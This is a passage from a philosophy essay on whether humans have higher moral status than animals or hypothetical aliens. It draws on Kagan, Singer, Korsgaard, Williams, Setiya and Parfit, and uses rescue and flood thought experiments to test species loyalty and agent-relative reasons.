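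Other defenders appeal to human nature, saying that a man with severe brain damage still has a rational nature, even though the damage keeps him from using it. Kagan once suggested something similar, that an individual's interests count for more if typical adults of its species are persons. Singer replied that natural law philosophers have long defended this idea and others have long criticized it. Lloyd asks why species is the relevant group. Imagine that gene editing splits humanity into two species, A-humans and B-humans, which can't interbreed but are otherwise alike. A freak mutation then leaves every A-human in the next generation with a severe cognitive impairment, which only a few B-humans have. If status depends on what is typical of a species, the impaired A-humans have a lower status than B-humans with exactly the same condition, which seems wrong.

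A natural law philosopher can say that a kind's nature doesn't depend on what most of its members are like, so the mutation damaged the A-humans without changing what they are. But the alien also belongs to a rational kind, so its nature gives it the same dignity. If the philosopher says that dignity comes specifically from human nature, the view becomes hard to distinguish from the claim that being human matters in itself.

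### Beings who might rank above us

The table gives the answers for the crash. The last two columns show whose pain matters more when the pains are equal and the human is an ordinary adult.

| Source of extra weight | Does it give the alien a reason to care? | Does it cover every human? | Alien with equal abilities | Alien with greater abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being human | Yes | Yes | The human's | The human's |
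| Rational nature | Yes | No | Neither | Neither if status has a ceiling, otherwise the alien's |
| Being someone who is or could have been a person | Yes | Nearly | Neither | Probably the alien's, on Kagan's version |
| Dignity from God | Yes, if God's purposes bind every agent | Yes, if God gives it to all | Depends on the religion | Depends on the religion |
| Belonging to a rational kind | Yes | Yes | Neither | Neither if status has a ceiling, otherwise the alien's |

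Kagan argues that the features that make a being matter come in degrees, and that a being with more of them should count for more unless there is some special explanation. This reasoning puts humans above dogs, but it would also put an alien with sufficiently greater abilities above humans. Suppose, for simplicity, that status works as a multiplier, with humans at 1 and this alien at 2. A human's pain would then have to be more than twice as bad as the alien's to take priority. Kagan calls the possibility of such beings humbling but not unacceptable.

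Philosophers have mostly debated this question about humans who radically enhance themselves, but the argument doesn't depend on the superior beings' origin. Nicholas Agar argues that enhancement could create "post-persons" with a higher moral status than ordinary persons, and that creating them would be wrong. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the first claim but disputes the second.

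Advocates of the broadly Kantian *respect model* doubt that anyone could have a higher moral status than persons, because they think everyone who can act on reasons and answer for doing so is owed the same respect. Our practice gives this some support. We train dogs and reason with people, and it isn't obvious what further kind of treatment we would owe to someone who reasoned even better. But perhaps we can't think of one because of our own limits. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further and argues that the respect model itself commits its advocates to a higher status for radically enhanced persons. Arneson's question about height also challenges the model, because its advocates must justify a ceiling on status as well as a threshold for it.

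Kagan has an argument for treating ordinary humans as equals, but it offers little protection from a cleverer species. He thinks moral rules should suit the agents who have to follow them. Agents like us are bad at measuring one another's minds, so we should probably use no more than half a dozen levels of status, with all ordinary adults on one level. But Kagan allows that agents with better judgment could use more levels, and that we might have to add some if we met superior beings. An alien that could measure minds accurately might therefore have no reason to treat all humans as equals of one another, and even less reason to treat them as its own equals.

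Even if no being could have a higher moral status than ours, we wouldn't be guaranteed an equal say in politics. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* notes that adults are usually thought entitled to set up political systems that children can't take part in, and that much more capable beings might be entitled to do the same to us. Our reason for excluding children from voting isn't that we think they matter less, so these beings could exclude us while regarding us as their moral equals.

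Beings with lower moral status can still have strong moral protections. Kagan thinks that animals count for less than people, but he calls our treatment of them a "moral horror of unspeakable proportions." On one version of the hierarchy that Lloyd describes, an agent may inflict pain only if doing so produces at least *m* times as much pleasure, where *m* rises with the victim's status. If *m* is 100 for humans, even an alien that ranked far above us could hurt us only if doing so produced at least 100 times as much pleasure as pain.

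### Is being human the right sort of reason?

Only some religious views and the secular claim that being human counts in itself put humans ahead of all nonhuman persons. Against the secular claim, Singer argues that like interests should get like weight. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Jaquet presents Kagan's response as a dilemma about the word "like."

If interests are alike when they make an equal difference to welfare, the principle conflicts with some common intuitions, such as the one about deserved suffering. If interests are alike only when they match in every *morally relevant* way, the principle avoids these conflicts, but it no longer settles whether being human is morally relevant.

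Singer replies that someone who accepts equal consideration can still justify punishing the guilty, since punishment deters crime. Jaquet thinks this misses the point, because the intuition is that deserved suffering counts for less, whether or not we should inflict it. Singer also argues that equal consideration is the best way to understand human equality. Jaquet answers that giving equal weight to equal *human* interests would explain human equality just as well.

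Kagan adds that Singer relies on intuition too. According to BioEdge's *Peter Singer under fire, again*, Kagan argues that only intuition supports drawing the line between beings that can feel and things that can't. DeGrazia thinks Kagan is too quick to assume that things without feeling have interests at all. If they don't, plants have no interests to weigh, and Singer needs no special intuition to leave them out. Singer still needs an intuition that suffering matters whoever has it. But most defenders of human priority accept that as well, and then need a further intuition about species, which Singer rejects. So both sides rely on intuition, but the defender relies on more of it.

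Director defends speciesists by pointing out that many able and well-informed philosophers are on each side, and argues that it makes no sense to call someone's view a prejudice while regarding them as equally rational, informed and sincere. This is a fair point about how to treat opponents, and perhaps about rationality, but Director is careful not to claim that speciesism is true. It may also matter that everyone on Director's long list of disputants is human, since the balance of informed opinion might be quite different if half of them were aliens.

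Jaquet thinks that Singer's argument fails and offers a replacement:

1. We should give equal weight to the equal interests of beings that differ only in merely biological ways.
2. Being human is a merely biological property.
3. So we should give equal weight to the equal interests of humans and non-humans.

A *merely* biological property is one that a being has because it has a body, and that implies nothing about its mind. Jaquet's examples are skin color, eye color and sex. He argues that being human is also merely biological, because some humans have such severe impairments that we can't infer anything definite about someone's mind from the fact that they are human. James Rachels made a similar point with a science fiction story about a Martian teacher whose students on Earth abuse him. His mind is just like theirs and only his body differs, which seems a poor reason to treat him worse.

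Parenthood is an apparent counterexample, because it is biological and seems to matter a great deal, but its importance doesn't seem to rest on biology. Jaquet imagines that Jim, who is infertile, steals Sam's sperm to inseminate Pam, who wants a child with Jim. Jim, not Sam, owes the resulting daughter a parent's care. Jaquet also thinks it would be wrong to favor a biological child over an adopted one merely because of biology. Age is another possible exception, since we don't let ten-year-olds drive, but the age that matters is the mind's. If a surgeon could move a twenty-year-old's mind into a ten-year-old's body, we should presumably let that person drive.

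These replies work, and Jaquet's first premise fits a wide range of cases. Someone who is sure that being human matters in itself can still consistently reject the premise by insisting that species is the one exception. But the exception needs support, and the only support available is the intuition about humans. That intuition would be more convincing if the same person also had it when the victim was the Martian teacher.

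The argument does not affect the Kantian view, because rationality belongs to the mind, or the religious view that dignity comes from God. It may affect modal personism, because when an impaired human and a dog have equal minds, their genes may be the main reason that only the human could easily have been a person.

### Is the intuition self-serving?

Another way to attack the intuition is to explain why people would have it even if it were false. *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?*, by Kahane and Caviola, sets out a strong version of this argument. In this version, intuitions that favor humans respond to mere species membership and come from group self-interest, a taste for social hierarchy and discomfort about eating meat. Species membership and group power are irrelevant to moral status, and judgments with such motives are unlikely to be true, so the intuitions give us no reason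 to believe that humans matter more.

Several studies support parts of this:

- Participants thought it was more wrong to kill 10 permanently unconscious patients to save 100 others than to kill 10 puppies to save 100 puppies, although they rated the puppies as more able to suffer.
- Among 257 participants, speciesist attitudes correlated with racism (0.32) and sexism (0.41).
- In a choice between one human and 100 dogs, 61% of adults saved the human, while 71% of children saved the dogs. The children were between 6 and 10 years old and rated the minds of humans and dogs much as the adults did.
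- Meat-eaters who read ethical arguments for vegetarianism endorsed speciesism more strongly afterward than those who read arguments about health.

Kahane and Caviola nevertheless call the argument's first premise premature and too strong, because some of the many things that shape these intuitions may be morally relevant. They conclude only that the real gap in status between humans and animals is probably much smaller than most people think.

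That caution seems right. A correlation of 0.32 means that differences in racism account for only about a tenth of the variation in speciesism. Children's answers are not obviously better evidence than adults' either, especially as 35% of the children chose to save a single dog over a human. The defender also denies that species is irrelevant to moral status, and if being human did matter in itself, we would expect sound intuitions to respond to it. Jaquet's own warning that speciesism taints our intuitions likewise applies only if we already know that speciesism is wrong.

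Kagan suggested that a human's toothache matters more than an equally painful toothache in a mouse. Lloyd attacks this intuition without assuming that species is irrelevant. Lloyd points out that besides hurting, a toothache keeps a person from working and enjoying their friends. To remove that difference, Lloyd imagines a human and a dog who each stub a toe while doing nothing in particular, feel equal pain, and forget it at once. Lloyd finds no difference in importance between the two pains. Readers who still see one may do so only because they find it harder to imagine being a dog.

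The most serious problem is that aliens could have the same kind of intuition. If they evolved in competing groups and benefited from ranking themselves first, they would probably find it just as obvious that *aliens* matter more, whoever is judging. The two claims contradict each other, so at least one species would be wrong, and neither could tell from the strength of its conviction whether it was mistaken. A human who knew this would need evidence for human priority that didn't come from being human. Appealing to revelation may not settle the matter, because the aliens could have their own scripture.

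The agent-relative claim withstands these objections better. "Humans may favor humans" and "aliens may favor aliens" can both be true, so discovering that aliens have the matching intuition gives humans no reason to abandon their own. Lloyd's point about imagination also does little to weaken the claim, since someone who favors their own kind can fully accept that the dog's pain is just as bad.

Self-interest is still a worry for both claims. A permission to favor humans is convenient for humans, particularly those who eat meat, and the studies that Kahane and Caviola describe don't show which of the two claims their participants had in mind. We can check for self-interest by seeing whether people still grant the permission when it disadvantages them, and some participants in the alien experiments did say that an alien should save its own kind over a human. Jaquet suspects that evolution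 also explains why we favor relatives over strangers, and would discount that intuition too. But anyone who rejects species loyalty on this ground alone should equally doubt that a mother may save her own child first.

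## Whether anything can matter more from no one's point of view

The claim that a human's pain matters more than another animal's, whoever is judging, raises the question "More to whom?" Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher at Harvard, thinks there is almost no good answer. In *Are People More Important than the Other Animals?*, the first chapter of *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she says that calling humans more important than other animals is "not so much false as (nearly) incoherent."

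### Importance is always to someone

Korsgaard holds that all value is *tethered*, meaning that nothing can be important without being important to some creature, or good without being good for some creature. Acorns, for example, matter because they matter to squirrels. Humans matter more than squirrels to most humans, and squirrels presumably matter more to squirrels. To ask which of them matters more *absolutely*, we would need a standpoint that belonged to no one, and every standpoint belongs to someone. Williams also denied that there is a cosmic point of view, but he did so to defend putting humans first, whereas Korsgaard wants to remove an excuse for how we treat animals.

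Korsgaard doesn't think value is a matter of opinion. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, something has absolute value if it is good from every point of view. "There is no difference between being absolute and being relative to everyone," she writes. The claim that humans matter more is therefore only *nearly* incoherent, since it would make sense if human good mattered more than the other animals' own good even from the animals' point of view. In *Fellow Creatures*, a review that shares the book's title, Bernstein asks whether anyone could seriously defend the idea that human good is part of a mountain goat's good. Korsgaard thinks this could be plausible only if human good were the purpose toward which everything in the world strives.

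A believer might answer that humans matter more to God. When the philosopher Linda Zagzebski raised this possibility, Korsgaard replied that mattering more to God wouldn't make humans more important absolutely without a further theory connecting God with absolute value.

Someone else might point out that a person has plans for decades ahead, while a rabbit has no idea of its life as a whole. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, Korsgaard answers that the rabbit's life is still all it has, and that when the rabbit dies, it loses everything of value to it, except perhaps its young. She finds something "imponderable" about such comparisons. But she also suggests that some things are better or worse for creatures with more unified selves, which could explain why we would save a person before a rabbit. It is hard to see how she can hold both views, since this explanation relies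 on such a comparison. Even if the explanation works, it covers only cases where the human has more to lose, while human priority is about cases where the losses are equal.

Tethered value also has consequences that are hard to accept. Korsgaard denies that goods add up across creatures, because the sum of what is good for you and what is good for me need not be good for anyone. If two outcomes benefit different creatures, neither outcome is better. *Fellow Creatures*, a review in the journal *Philosophy*, describes a world containing only one blob-fish and calls it implausible that our world is no better. Korsgaard accepts this implication. She would also have to deny that the deaths of a thousand islanders are a worse outcome than the death of one person somewhere else, and she would need another reason why a pilot should spare the thousand.

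Sebo (2019), in another review of *Fellow Creatures*, thinks Korsgaard can avoid this. Even if nothing is good unless someone values it, we could still value a total, such as the total amount of pleasure. A defender of human priority could similarly say that things are valuable because people value them, and that people value human welfare most. But then the extra weight comes from what humans value, and aliens with different values would give it to someone else.

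### The reply from pain

The most natural reply to Korsgaard is that a reason to end pain seems to hold for anyone. Nagel's burn patient, who couldn't see why his neighbor's pain should concern him, seemed to be missing something obvious. The neighbor's pain is bad for the neighbor, and that seems to give a reason to anyone who could stop it, so the reply doesn't require pain to be bad without being bad for someone.

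Korsgaard agrees that everyone has such a reason, but she thinks it needs an argument. She denies that something's being good for a particular creature directly gives anyone else a reason to promote it. Her own argument is Kantian, and the alien pilot who could save a week by killing everyone on an island can illustrate it:

1. In choosing the short route, the pilot treats the saved week as worth pursuing.
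2. As a rational agent, it can't just be pushed along by a desire. It has to regard the saved week as good absolutely, so that others have a reason to respect its pursuit.
3. Its only basis for this is that the week is good for it.
4. Things can be good or bad for the islanders too, so the pilot has the same basis for treating their good as good absolutely.

Kant applied this reasoning only to rational beings. Korsgaard's *Précis of fellow creatures* (2022) bases it on simply being a creature for whom things can go well or badly, so the argument covers animals too.

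The second step is the doubtful one. *Fellow Creatures* (2020), a review in *Mind*, asks why we should treat what is good for us as part of a universal good, and finds "because it is good for us" an uninformative answer. The pilot could say that it wants the week without claiming that anyone else should care. Sebo is also somewhat skeptical of the argument in the human case, but thinks that anyone who accepts it there should accept it for animals.

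The reply from pain also suggests a reading of "humans matter more" on which every agent has more reason to help a human than to help a non-human with as much to lose. This is a claim about what agents should do, and it doesn't require anyone to occupy the point of view of the universe. Korsgaard might answer that the goat would never agree. But *Animal Selves and the Good* says that everyone who can think about value must acknowledge what is absolutely valuable. Goats can't think about value, so their agreement shouldn't be needed. An alien who can think about value might acknowledge a reason that goes against its interests, as people often do.

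So the claim that humans matter more seems meaningful, but Korsgaard's question makes it harder to believe. When a human's pain and an animal's pain are equally bad for those who feel them, any extra reason to relieve the human's pain must come from something other than how bad it is for the human.

### What survives of the property-based defenses

If Korsgaard is right, the bare claim that being human makes someone's interests count for more is nearly meaningless, and so is Kagan's ranking of creatures by their mental abilities. We would then no longer rank above dogs, but we would not rank below an alien species with far greater minds either. Its members could say only that humans matter less to them.

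In *On the Value of People and Animals*, Korsgaard points out that for Kant, something with dignity has no equivalent and can't be exchanged for anything else. This value is non-comparative, so nobody can have more dignity than anyone else. Korsgaard thinks animals have dignity too, because their lives matter to them.

Rationality still explains why the alien and the human have duties and the octopus presumably doesn't. But having duties is different from being owed them, and Korsgaard thinks Kant was wrong to treat the two as going together. She says that a human who can't reason is a rational being whose functioning is impaired, rather than a different kind of being. Sebo objects that we could just as well call such a person non-rational and judge how well their life goes by a standard that suits them. Either way, being rational by nature doesn't make anyone's pain count for more.

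Korsgaard's position leaves more room for favoring one's own kind than for claiming that humans matter more. She accepts a limited partiality toward those who are more important to us, but denies that it commits us to thinking them more valuable absolutely. According to The New York Review of Books, she considers whether we may put our own species first in a life-or-death emergency, such as when rats are spreading plague. The reviewer adds that this is far from allowing people to kill animals routinely for the pleasure of eating them.

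### Reasons that no motive leads to

Even if every agent should put humans first, or at least should not kill them, Williams's work on reasons raises a further doubt about whether such a principle gives an alien any reason to follow it.

Williams argued that all reasons are *internal*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant that an agent has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve a motive that the agent has, or could reach by sound deliberation from its present beliefs and motives. He thought it was confused to suppose that there are *external* reasons, which an agent would have even if acting on them served no such motive.

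On this view, what we have reason to do can differ from what we feel like doing. In Williams's example, someone wants gin and doesn't know that the glass in front of him contains petrol. He wants to drink what's in the glass but has a reason not to, because he would lose the desire if he knew the truth. Williams also thought deliberation could start from many things besides desires, such as loyalties, emotional reactions and long-term projects.

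Williams argues that a reason has to be something an agent could act on, so it must be able to explain what the agent does. If the alien pilot knows everything about the islanders and thinks clearly, but still feels no inclination to spare them, the supposed reason could never explain the pilot's sparing them. Williams would conclude that the pilot has no such reason.

Many pilots would have such a reason anyway. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about a bank robber, who probably wants to be part of society and to be loved and admired. He can probably reason from those desires to the conclusion that he shouldn't rob banks. An alien that would be ashamed to tell its children about the island may be able to reason in a similar way. But if the reason depends on shame, a pilot who would feel none doesn't have it.

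This objection affects equal consideration and the ban on killing as much as human priority, since all of them are supposed to give reasons to every agent. It doesn't support loyalty over these principles either. If a human rescuer doesn't care about humanity and no deliberation would change that, he has no internal reason to favor the man over the octopus.

We could still say that a moral demand applies to the pilot, and that killing the islanders is wrong. Korsgaard discusses a bleaker view, on which morality rests only on reciprocity. She points out that it would permit beings who neither feared us nor felt sympathy for us to enslave or kill us. Williams's thesis about reasons doesn't imply that, but it does make blame awkward, because he thought that blaming someone means treating them as having had a reason to do the right thing.

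A Kantian has the stronger reply that some motives can be reached from any starting point. Williams recognized this possibility and called it a limiting case of his own view. If Korsgaard's argument about the pilot works, even the coldest alien can reason from wanting to save a week to respecting the islanders' lives. Williams rejected Kantian arguments of this kind on other grounds, but his claim that all reasons are internal doesn't refute them. A defender of human priority would need a similar argument for the conclusion that humans come first, but Korsgaard's conclusion is that creatures matter equally.

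### Savulescu and Grau on external reasons

Savulescu thinks Williams is wrong about reasons. In passages that Grau quotes, Savulescu says we have a reason to relieve someone's pain because pain is bad, whatever we feel about it. He thinks Williams's view has the absurd consequence that parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them.

Grau replies that this ignores the role of deliberation. Parents who feel nothing now might come to care if they reflected and used their imagination, in which case they already have a reason to care. This answers the objection for most indifferent parents. But there could be a parent whom no amount of sound deliberation would move. Williams has to say that this parent has no reason to care, and many people will side with Savulescu on that case.

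Grau's other reply, which is more important for human priority, is that even if external reasons exist, one of them could be a reason for humans to care about humanity. Grau suspects that any case for an external reason to care about one's own child would look much like the case for an external reason to care about one's fellow humans. So Savulescu could be right about Williams's theory of reasons without refuting the human prejudice.

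That is correct, but it only shows that such a reason is possible. Grau complains that Savulescu offers no specific argument for external reasons to value the capacities that make someone a person, but Grau offers none for an external reason to value humanity either. There is at least some support for an external reason to relieve pain, since almost anyone who has been in agony will find it hard to believe that it gave other people no reason to help.

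Grau's suggested reason is also a reason for *humans*. It would apply to a human who felt no loyalty to humanity, but not to an alien. An "external" reason is one that doesn't depend on the agent's motives, which leaves open which agents have it. Savulescu's reason to relieve pain does apply to the alien, but it applies just as much when the victim is an octopus.

### Setiya's humanism

In "Humanism" (2018), Kieran Setiya argues that we have a reason to care about human beings that doesn't apply to other animals, and that humans have rights against us that other animals lack. Both claims cover people born with severe cognitive disabilities, because the reason to care about someone is that they are human, whatever they can do.

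Setiya thinks this defense needs an Aristotelian view of practical reason, on which the standards for reasoning well about what to do depend on the reasoner's form of life. Similarly, being unable to see in the dark is a defect in an owl but not in a human. If reasoning well as a human includes giving special weight to other humans, then a rescuer who sees no more reason to help a man than to help an octopus is reasoning badly, even if he has no desire to help anyone.

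The Aristotelian view lets a reason apply to every human without applying to every rational being. Other views of practical reason would cause trouble. If the standards are the same for all rational beings, as Kant thought, a perfectly rational alien should also see why being human matters, and nothing about rationality itself singles out our species. If reasons depend on each individual's motives, as Williams thought, humans who don't care about humanity might be exempt.

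Rational beings with another form of life would have their own standards. These might require aliens to put aliens first, to treat all strangers alike, or to put the weakest creature first. Setiya's view therefore doesn't imply that everyone should favor their own kind. It gives an alien no reason to protect humans, though it allows that the alien may have one.

Korsgaard also draws on Aristotle, but for a theory of what is *good for* a creature. She thinks an alien's form of life would determine what is good for it, while the Kantian argument for respecting others would be the same for the alien as for us. On the view Setiya relies on, the alien's moral reasons might differ from ours as well.

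The main difficulty is deciding what belongs to the human standard. People are naturally inclined to fellow feeling, but also to cruelty and tribal hatred, and an Aristotelian has to explain why only fellow feeling is part of reasoning well. Answering that cruelty is wrong would be circular if human nature was supposed to explain why things are wrong. Sympathy for animals also comes naturally to many people, so even if the standard gives humans extra weight, it may not give them much.

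### Relative, relativist or unmoved

Imagine that the alien pilot has taken the low route and killed the islanders. A human says, "There was a reason to spare them," and the pilot isn't impressed. There are at least three possible explanations, and people often confuse them:

- **The reason refers to the agent.** The human had in mind the reason that the islanders were fellow humans. The pilot isn't human, so it never had this reason. It can agree that humans have it, and neither of them is making a mistake.
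- **The truth depends on a standpoint.** "The islanders should have been spared" is true by human standards and false by alien standards, and there is no further truth about who is right. This is relativism.
- **The reason fails to motivate.** The pilot really had a reason to spare the islanders but didn't care. If Williams is right, this can happen only when the pilot could have come to care by sound deliberation. If external reasons exist, it can happen even when the pilot couldn't.

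Someone who thinks that humans have a special reason to help humans can regard it as simply true that humans are, in Williams's phrase, "more important to us", just as parents have special reasons to help their own children. On this view, an alien who denied it would be wrong. Williams's phrase is easy to mistake for relativism, but a relativist has to say that the alien's denial could be true by alien standards.

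Korsgaard thinks that what is good for any creature should matter to everyone, so her view isn't relativism either. Setiya's humanism ties reasons to forms of life, but that doesn't make it relativism. If humans have a reason to care about humans, an alien anthropologist could discover this and report it correctly at home, even if the reason didn't apply to any alien.

Each explanation calls for a different response to the pilot. If the human's reason was loyalty to humans, repeating it more forcefully won't help, and the human needs a reason that applies to aliens. If relativism is true, the human can try to get the aliens to adopt human standards, but can't show that the aliens' standards are mistaken. If the pilot has a reason to stay away from the island but ignores it, an argument may help, provided the pilot hasn't thought the matter through. A pilot who already accepts the argument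 and still doesn't care will need some other incentive.

Humans can be unmoved too, but if Setiya is right, a man who feels nothing for strangers may still have a reason to help them because they are human. An alien may be so fond of humans that it always rescues them first, without thinking that other aliens have any reason to do the same.

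## What human partiality asks of outsiders

If the agent-relative claim is true, humans may favor humans, and the rescuer who gives the painkiller to the man instead of the octopus does nothing wrong. An alien watching from the beach might still wonder whether it has to help the rescuer, whether it has to avoid interfering, and whether it may favor other aliens in the same way.

### A permission is not a claim on anyone

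In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished two things that people often call "a right." I have a *liberty* to do something if I have no duty not to do it (Hohfeld's own word was "privilege"). I have a *claim* against you if you have a duty to me. If two people spot a coin that belongs to nobody, each has a liberty to pick it up, and neither has a duty to let the other take it first.

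A permission to favor humans is a liberty, so it doesn't by itself give outsiders a duty to stand aside. Suppose the dose has washed up on the beach and nobody owns it. The rescuer may run to get it for the man, but an alien that is fond of the octopus may run for it too. If the alien gets there first, it hasn't wronged the rescuer. If the rescuer owned the dose, the alien would have a duty not to snatch it. But that duty would come from ownership, and the rescuer would have the same complaint if he were taking the dose to the octopus.

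Steinhoff, in *Self-Defense as Claim Right, Liberty, and Act-Specific Agent-Relative Prerogative*, finds a similar gap in discussions of self-defense. If an attacker loses the right not to be harmed, the victim has a liberty to fight back. Steinhoff argues that this liberty can't explain why a ban on self-defense would wrong victims, so self-defense must also be a claim. Anyone who thinks aliens would wrong us by forbidding us to put humans first likewise needs to show that we have a claim against them. A mother seems to have a complaint against a stranger who holds her back from her drowning child, so perhaps close ties bring such claims, but it is much less clear that the tie between two human strangers does.

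Even if human partiality gave us a claim on outsiders, it would only be a claim that they not interfere while we help other humans. An alien could fully respect that claim while standing at a distance and watching a man suffer.

### Whose reason is it to climb Kilimanjaro?

Perhaps outsiders should care about humanity because we do, though Nagel doubts that one person's reasons always give other people reasons. In *The View from Nowhere*, he imagines someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro. The desire may give that person a good reason to climb it without giving anyone else a reason to help.

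As Korsgaard explains it, Nagel's view depends on how much authority one person's desires have over everyone else. If every desire gave everyone a reason to satisfy it, each desire would be "an act of legislation" for the whole human race. Nagel thinks people have this authority over what their own lives are like, which is why everyone has a reason to relieve a person's pain, but not over the world outside them. Suppose I want my statue to stand on campus after I am dead. I will never see it or even enjoy knowing it is there, so it would be odd if my wanting it gave other people a reason to put it up.

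Many humans hope that humanity will long outlive them. On Nagel's account, this hope is more like the wish for a statue, which gives a reason only to the person who has it, than like a headache, which gives anyone a reason to relieve it. An alien would have a reason to spare living humans the fear of extinction, because fear is unpleasant, but their hope would give it no reason to preserve humanity after they die. It would have a better reason to protect later humans, who would have lives of their own to lose, but that reason doesn't depend on what earlier humans hoped for.

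Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest that it is reasonable for me to go hungry in order to climb Kilimanjaro, but perhaps not to let you go hungry so that I can climb it. Likewise, a human may give up a great deal for humanity without being entitled to impose sacrifices on an alien for humanity's sake.

Korsgaard thinks Nagel gives up on shared reasons too early. Most people can explain what is good about their ambitions. A climber, for example, might talk about the views or about overcoming fear. In Korsgaard's example, a philosopher wants to write a book on Kant's ethics good enough to be required reading. The philosopher thinks someone should write such a book, and she wants to be that someone. Anyone could agree that the book should be written, but only her friends have a reason to care whether she is the one who writes it. Love often works the same way. A lover thinks someone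 should make the person they love happy and wants to be the one who does, but trying to stop anyone else from doing it would be a perversion of love.

Loyalty to humanity could have this structure too. A loyal human thinks human flourishing is good and wants to help bring it about. An alien could agree that it is good, but could say the same of alien flourishing. Korsgaard's lover doesn't think the darling's happiness is objectively more important than anyone else's, and a loyal human could likewise think human flourishing is no more important than alien flourishing. So the part of human loyalty that an alien can share gives it a reason to help humans, but no reason to put them first.

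Korsgaard also thinks we should help others with their projects out of respect for *them*, even if we don't much value the projects. She doesn't think we have to help everyone, but she thinks we have a reason to help someone nearby who needs it right away. If this applies to aliens, a passing alien would have some reason to give the rescuer a lift to the man, and the same reason to give a lift to someone on their way to the octopus.

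### Every kind may do the same

If every kind may favor its own, as Nozick said even of lions, then aliens may favor aliens. Suppose a drought leaves an unclaimed spring with enough water for a human village or an alien one, but not both. Each side may try to get the water for its own village, but that doesn't determine who should have it.

The symmetry is more alarming when the permission extends to killing. In another of Nozick's examples, the wind blows an innocent person down a well while you are trapped at the bottom. She will crush you and survive unless you vaporize her with a ray gun. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), some philosophers think you may shoot her, even though she has done nothing to lose her right to life, because you have an *agent-relative prerogative*, a permission to give extra weight to your own interests or those of people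 close to you. But she has one too, so if she also has a ray gun, she may shoot you first.

If such a prerogative covered one's whole species, humans and aliens could each permissibly kill innocent members of the other species to save members of their own. A human facing an alien army would need a different argument to show that the soldiers were doing wrong. The usual argument is that people who unjustly threaten others become *liable* to defensive harm, meaning they lose their right against it. This argument holds no matter who is judging, so aliens could use it too if humans attacked first.

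A defender of species loyalty could avoid this by limiting the permission to helping, as Qi does. Kagan and other critics doubt that anyone can draw the line there. If I may give my own interests extra weight when deciding whether to help you, it is hard to see why I may not also do so when deciding whether to harm you. Even if harming is harder to justify than not helping, the extra weight can still make a difference. Suppose an agent may kill one innocent person only to save at least ten others. An alien allowed to count each alien life three times could then kill a human to save only four aliens, since they would count as twelve.

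Philosophers who accept these prerogatives add principles to protect bystanders, since otherwise a starving person might be allowed to eat a baby. Humans have a particular interest in strict limits because we might be the bystanders in a conflict between two more powerful species.

It also matters whether species loyalty is a duty or merely permitted. If aliens had a duty to favor aliens, one who gave up the spring to save a human village would do wrong. Humans who might one day depend on alien generosity should therefore hope that such loyalty is optional.

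### When loyalty defeats itself

Derek Parfit argued that agent-relative moralities can fail by their own standards. Suppose a flood has stranded three humans and three aliens. A human with a boat is near one of the humans and two of the aliens, while an alien with a boat is near the third alien and the other two humans. Each rescuer has time for only one trip, so each can save either one of their own kind or two of the other.

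| | Alien saves one alien | Alien saves two humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Human saves one human** | 1 human and 1 alien live | 3 humans and no aliens live |
| **Human saves two aliens** | No humans and 3 aliens live | 2 humans and 2 aliens live |

Suppose a human rescuer can save either one human or two aliens, and an alien rescuer can save either one alien or two humans. Whatever the alien rescuer does, one more human survives if the human rescuer saves the human. The total is three instead of two if the alien rescuer saves the two humans, and one instead of none if it saves its own kind. The same reasoning applies to the alien rescuer. But if both put their own kind first, only one human and one alien survive, whereas two of each would survive if neither did, which is better for both species.

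Parfit calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* when this happens. By the definition Adams (1989) quotes, if everyone succeeds in following such a theory, this is certain to leave each person's aims worse achieved than if nobody had followed it. *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (Hammerton 2020) describes Parfit's own example, in which two parents can each save their own child from a lesser harm or the other's child from a greater one. If both save their own, both children end up worse off.

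The problem doesn't arise when everyone has the same aim. *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (Parfit 1979) contrasts agent-relative theories with agent-neutral ones, which avoid this kind of defeat by definition. Equal consideration, for example, would send each boat to the larger group, saving four lives instead of two. The view that humans matter more to everyone also avoids the problem. If one human counted for more than two aliens, both boats would go to the humans, and three humans and no aliens would survive, which is terrible for the aliens but fits the aim the theory gives everyone.

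A permission to favor one's own kind does not defeat itself in quite this way, because it leaves each rescuer free to save the other's two, so Parfit's argument counts mainly against a *duty* of species loyalty. Still, if both rescuers exercise the permission, the result is just as bad.

Prohibitions, such as the rule that no agent may itself kill a human, can be self-defeating in the same way as loyalty. Hammerton discusses a case by Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau in which Charlie and Debbie each have a powerful desire to kill and will each kill three children unless prevented. Each has a drug that would prevent one of their own killings if they took it, or two of the other's if they gave it away. If each tries to minimize their own killings, each takes their own drug and kills two children. If they swap drugs, each kills only one.

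Parfit's solution adds two rules for cases like these:

- Ideally, we should all do whatever would better achieve the aims of each.
- Each of us should do this if enough others will, where "enough" means that those who cooperate will achieve their aims better than if nobody had.

In the flood, "enough" is two, so the human should save the two aliens if the alien will save the two humans. Each can still care more about its own kind, since the arrangement benefits both. But Parfit's rule requires more than shrewdness. Suppose the human knew that the alien was already on its way to the two humans and that nothing could make it turn back. Saving the third human would then leave three human survivors, but the rule would still require the human to go to the aliens.

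One could object that these rules only fix the theory in the cases where it fails. Parfit replies that moral theories wrongly assess each person's act separately and neglect what people do together, though Frank Jackson disputes that this is a mistake. Others, including Kieran Setiya, argue that ordinary morality already prevents such cases from arising, and Hammerton notes that Parfit made a significant concession to earlier critics who argued this. For example, if the rescuers had promised to help each other's kind, each would already have a reason to cooperate. Whether the reason comes from Parfit's rules or from a promise, it supports a pact between the two species.

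Under such a pact, aliens have a reason to protect humans even if they don't care about us. But they have no reason to put us first, and they protect us for the sake of other aliens. If octopuses were also stranded in the flood, neither boat would go to them, because octopuses have nothing to offer in return.

A pact can fail because one side doesn't trust the other. If the human goes to the aliens while the alien saves its own, all three aliens live and no humans do. Parfit's second rule doesn't require anyone to take that risk unless enough others will cooperate, and two species that barely understand each other may have no way of knowing whether the other will.

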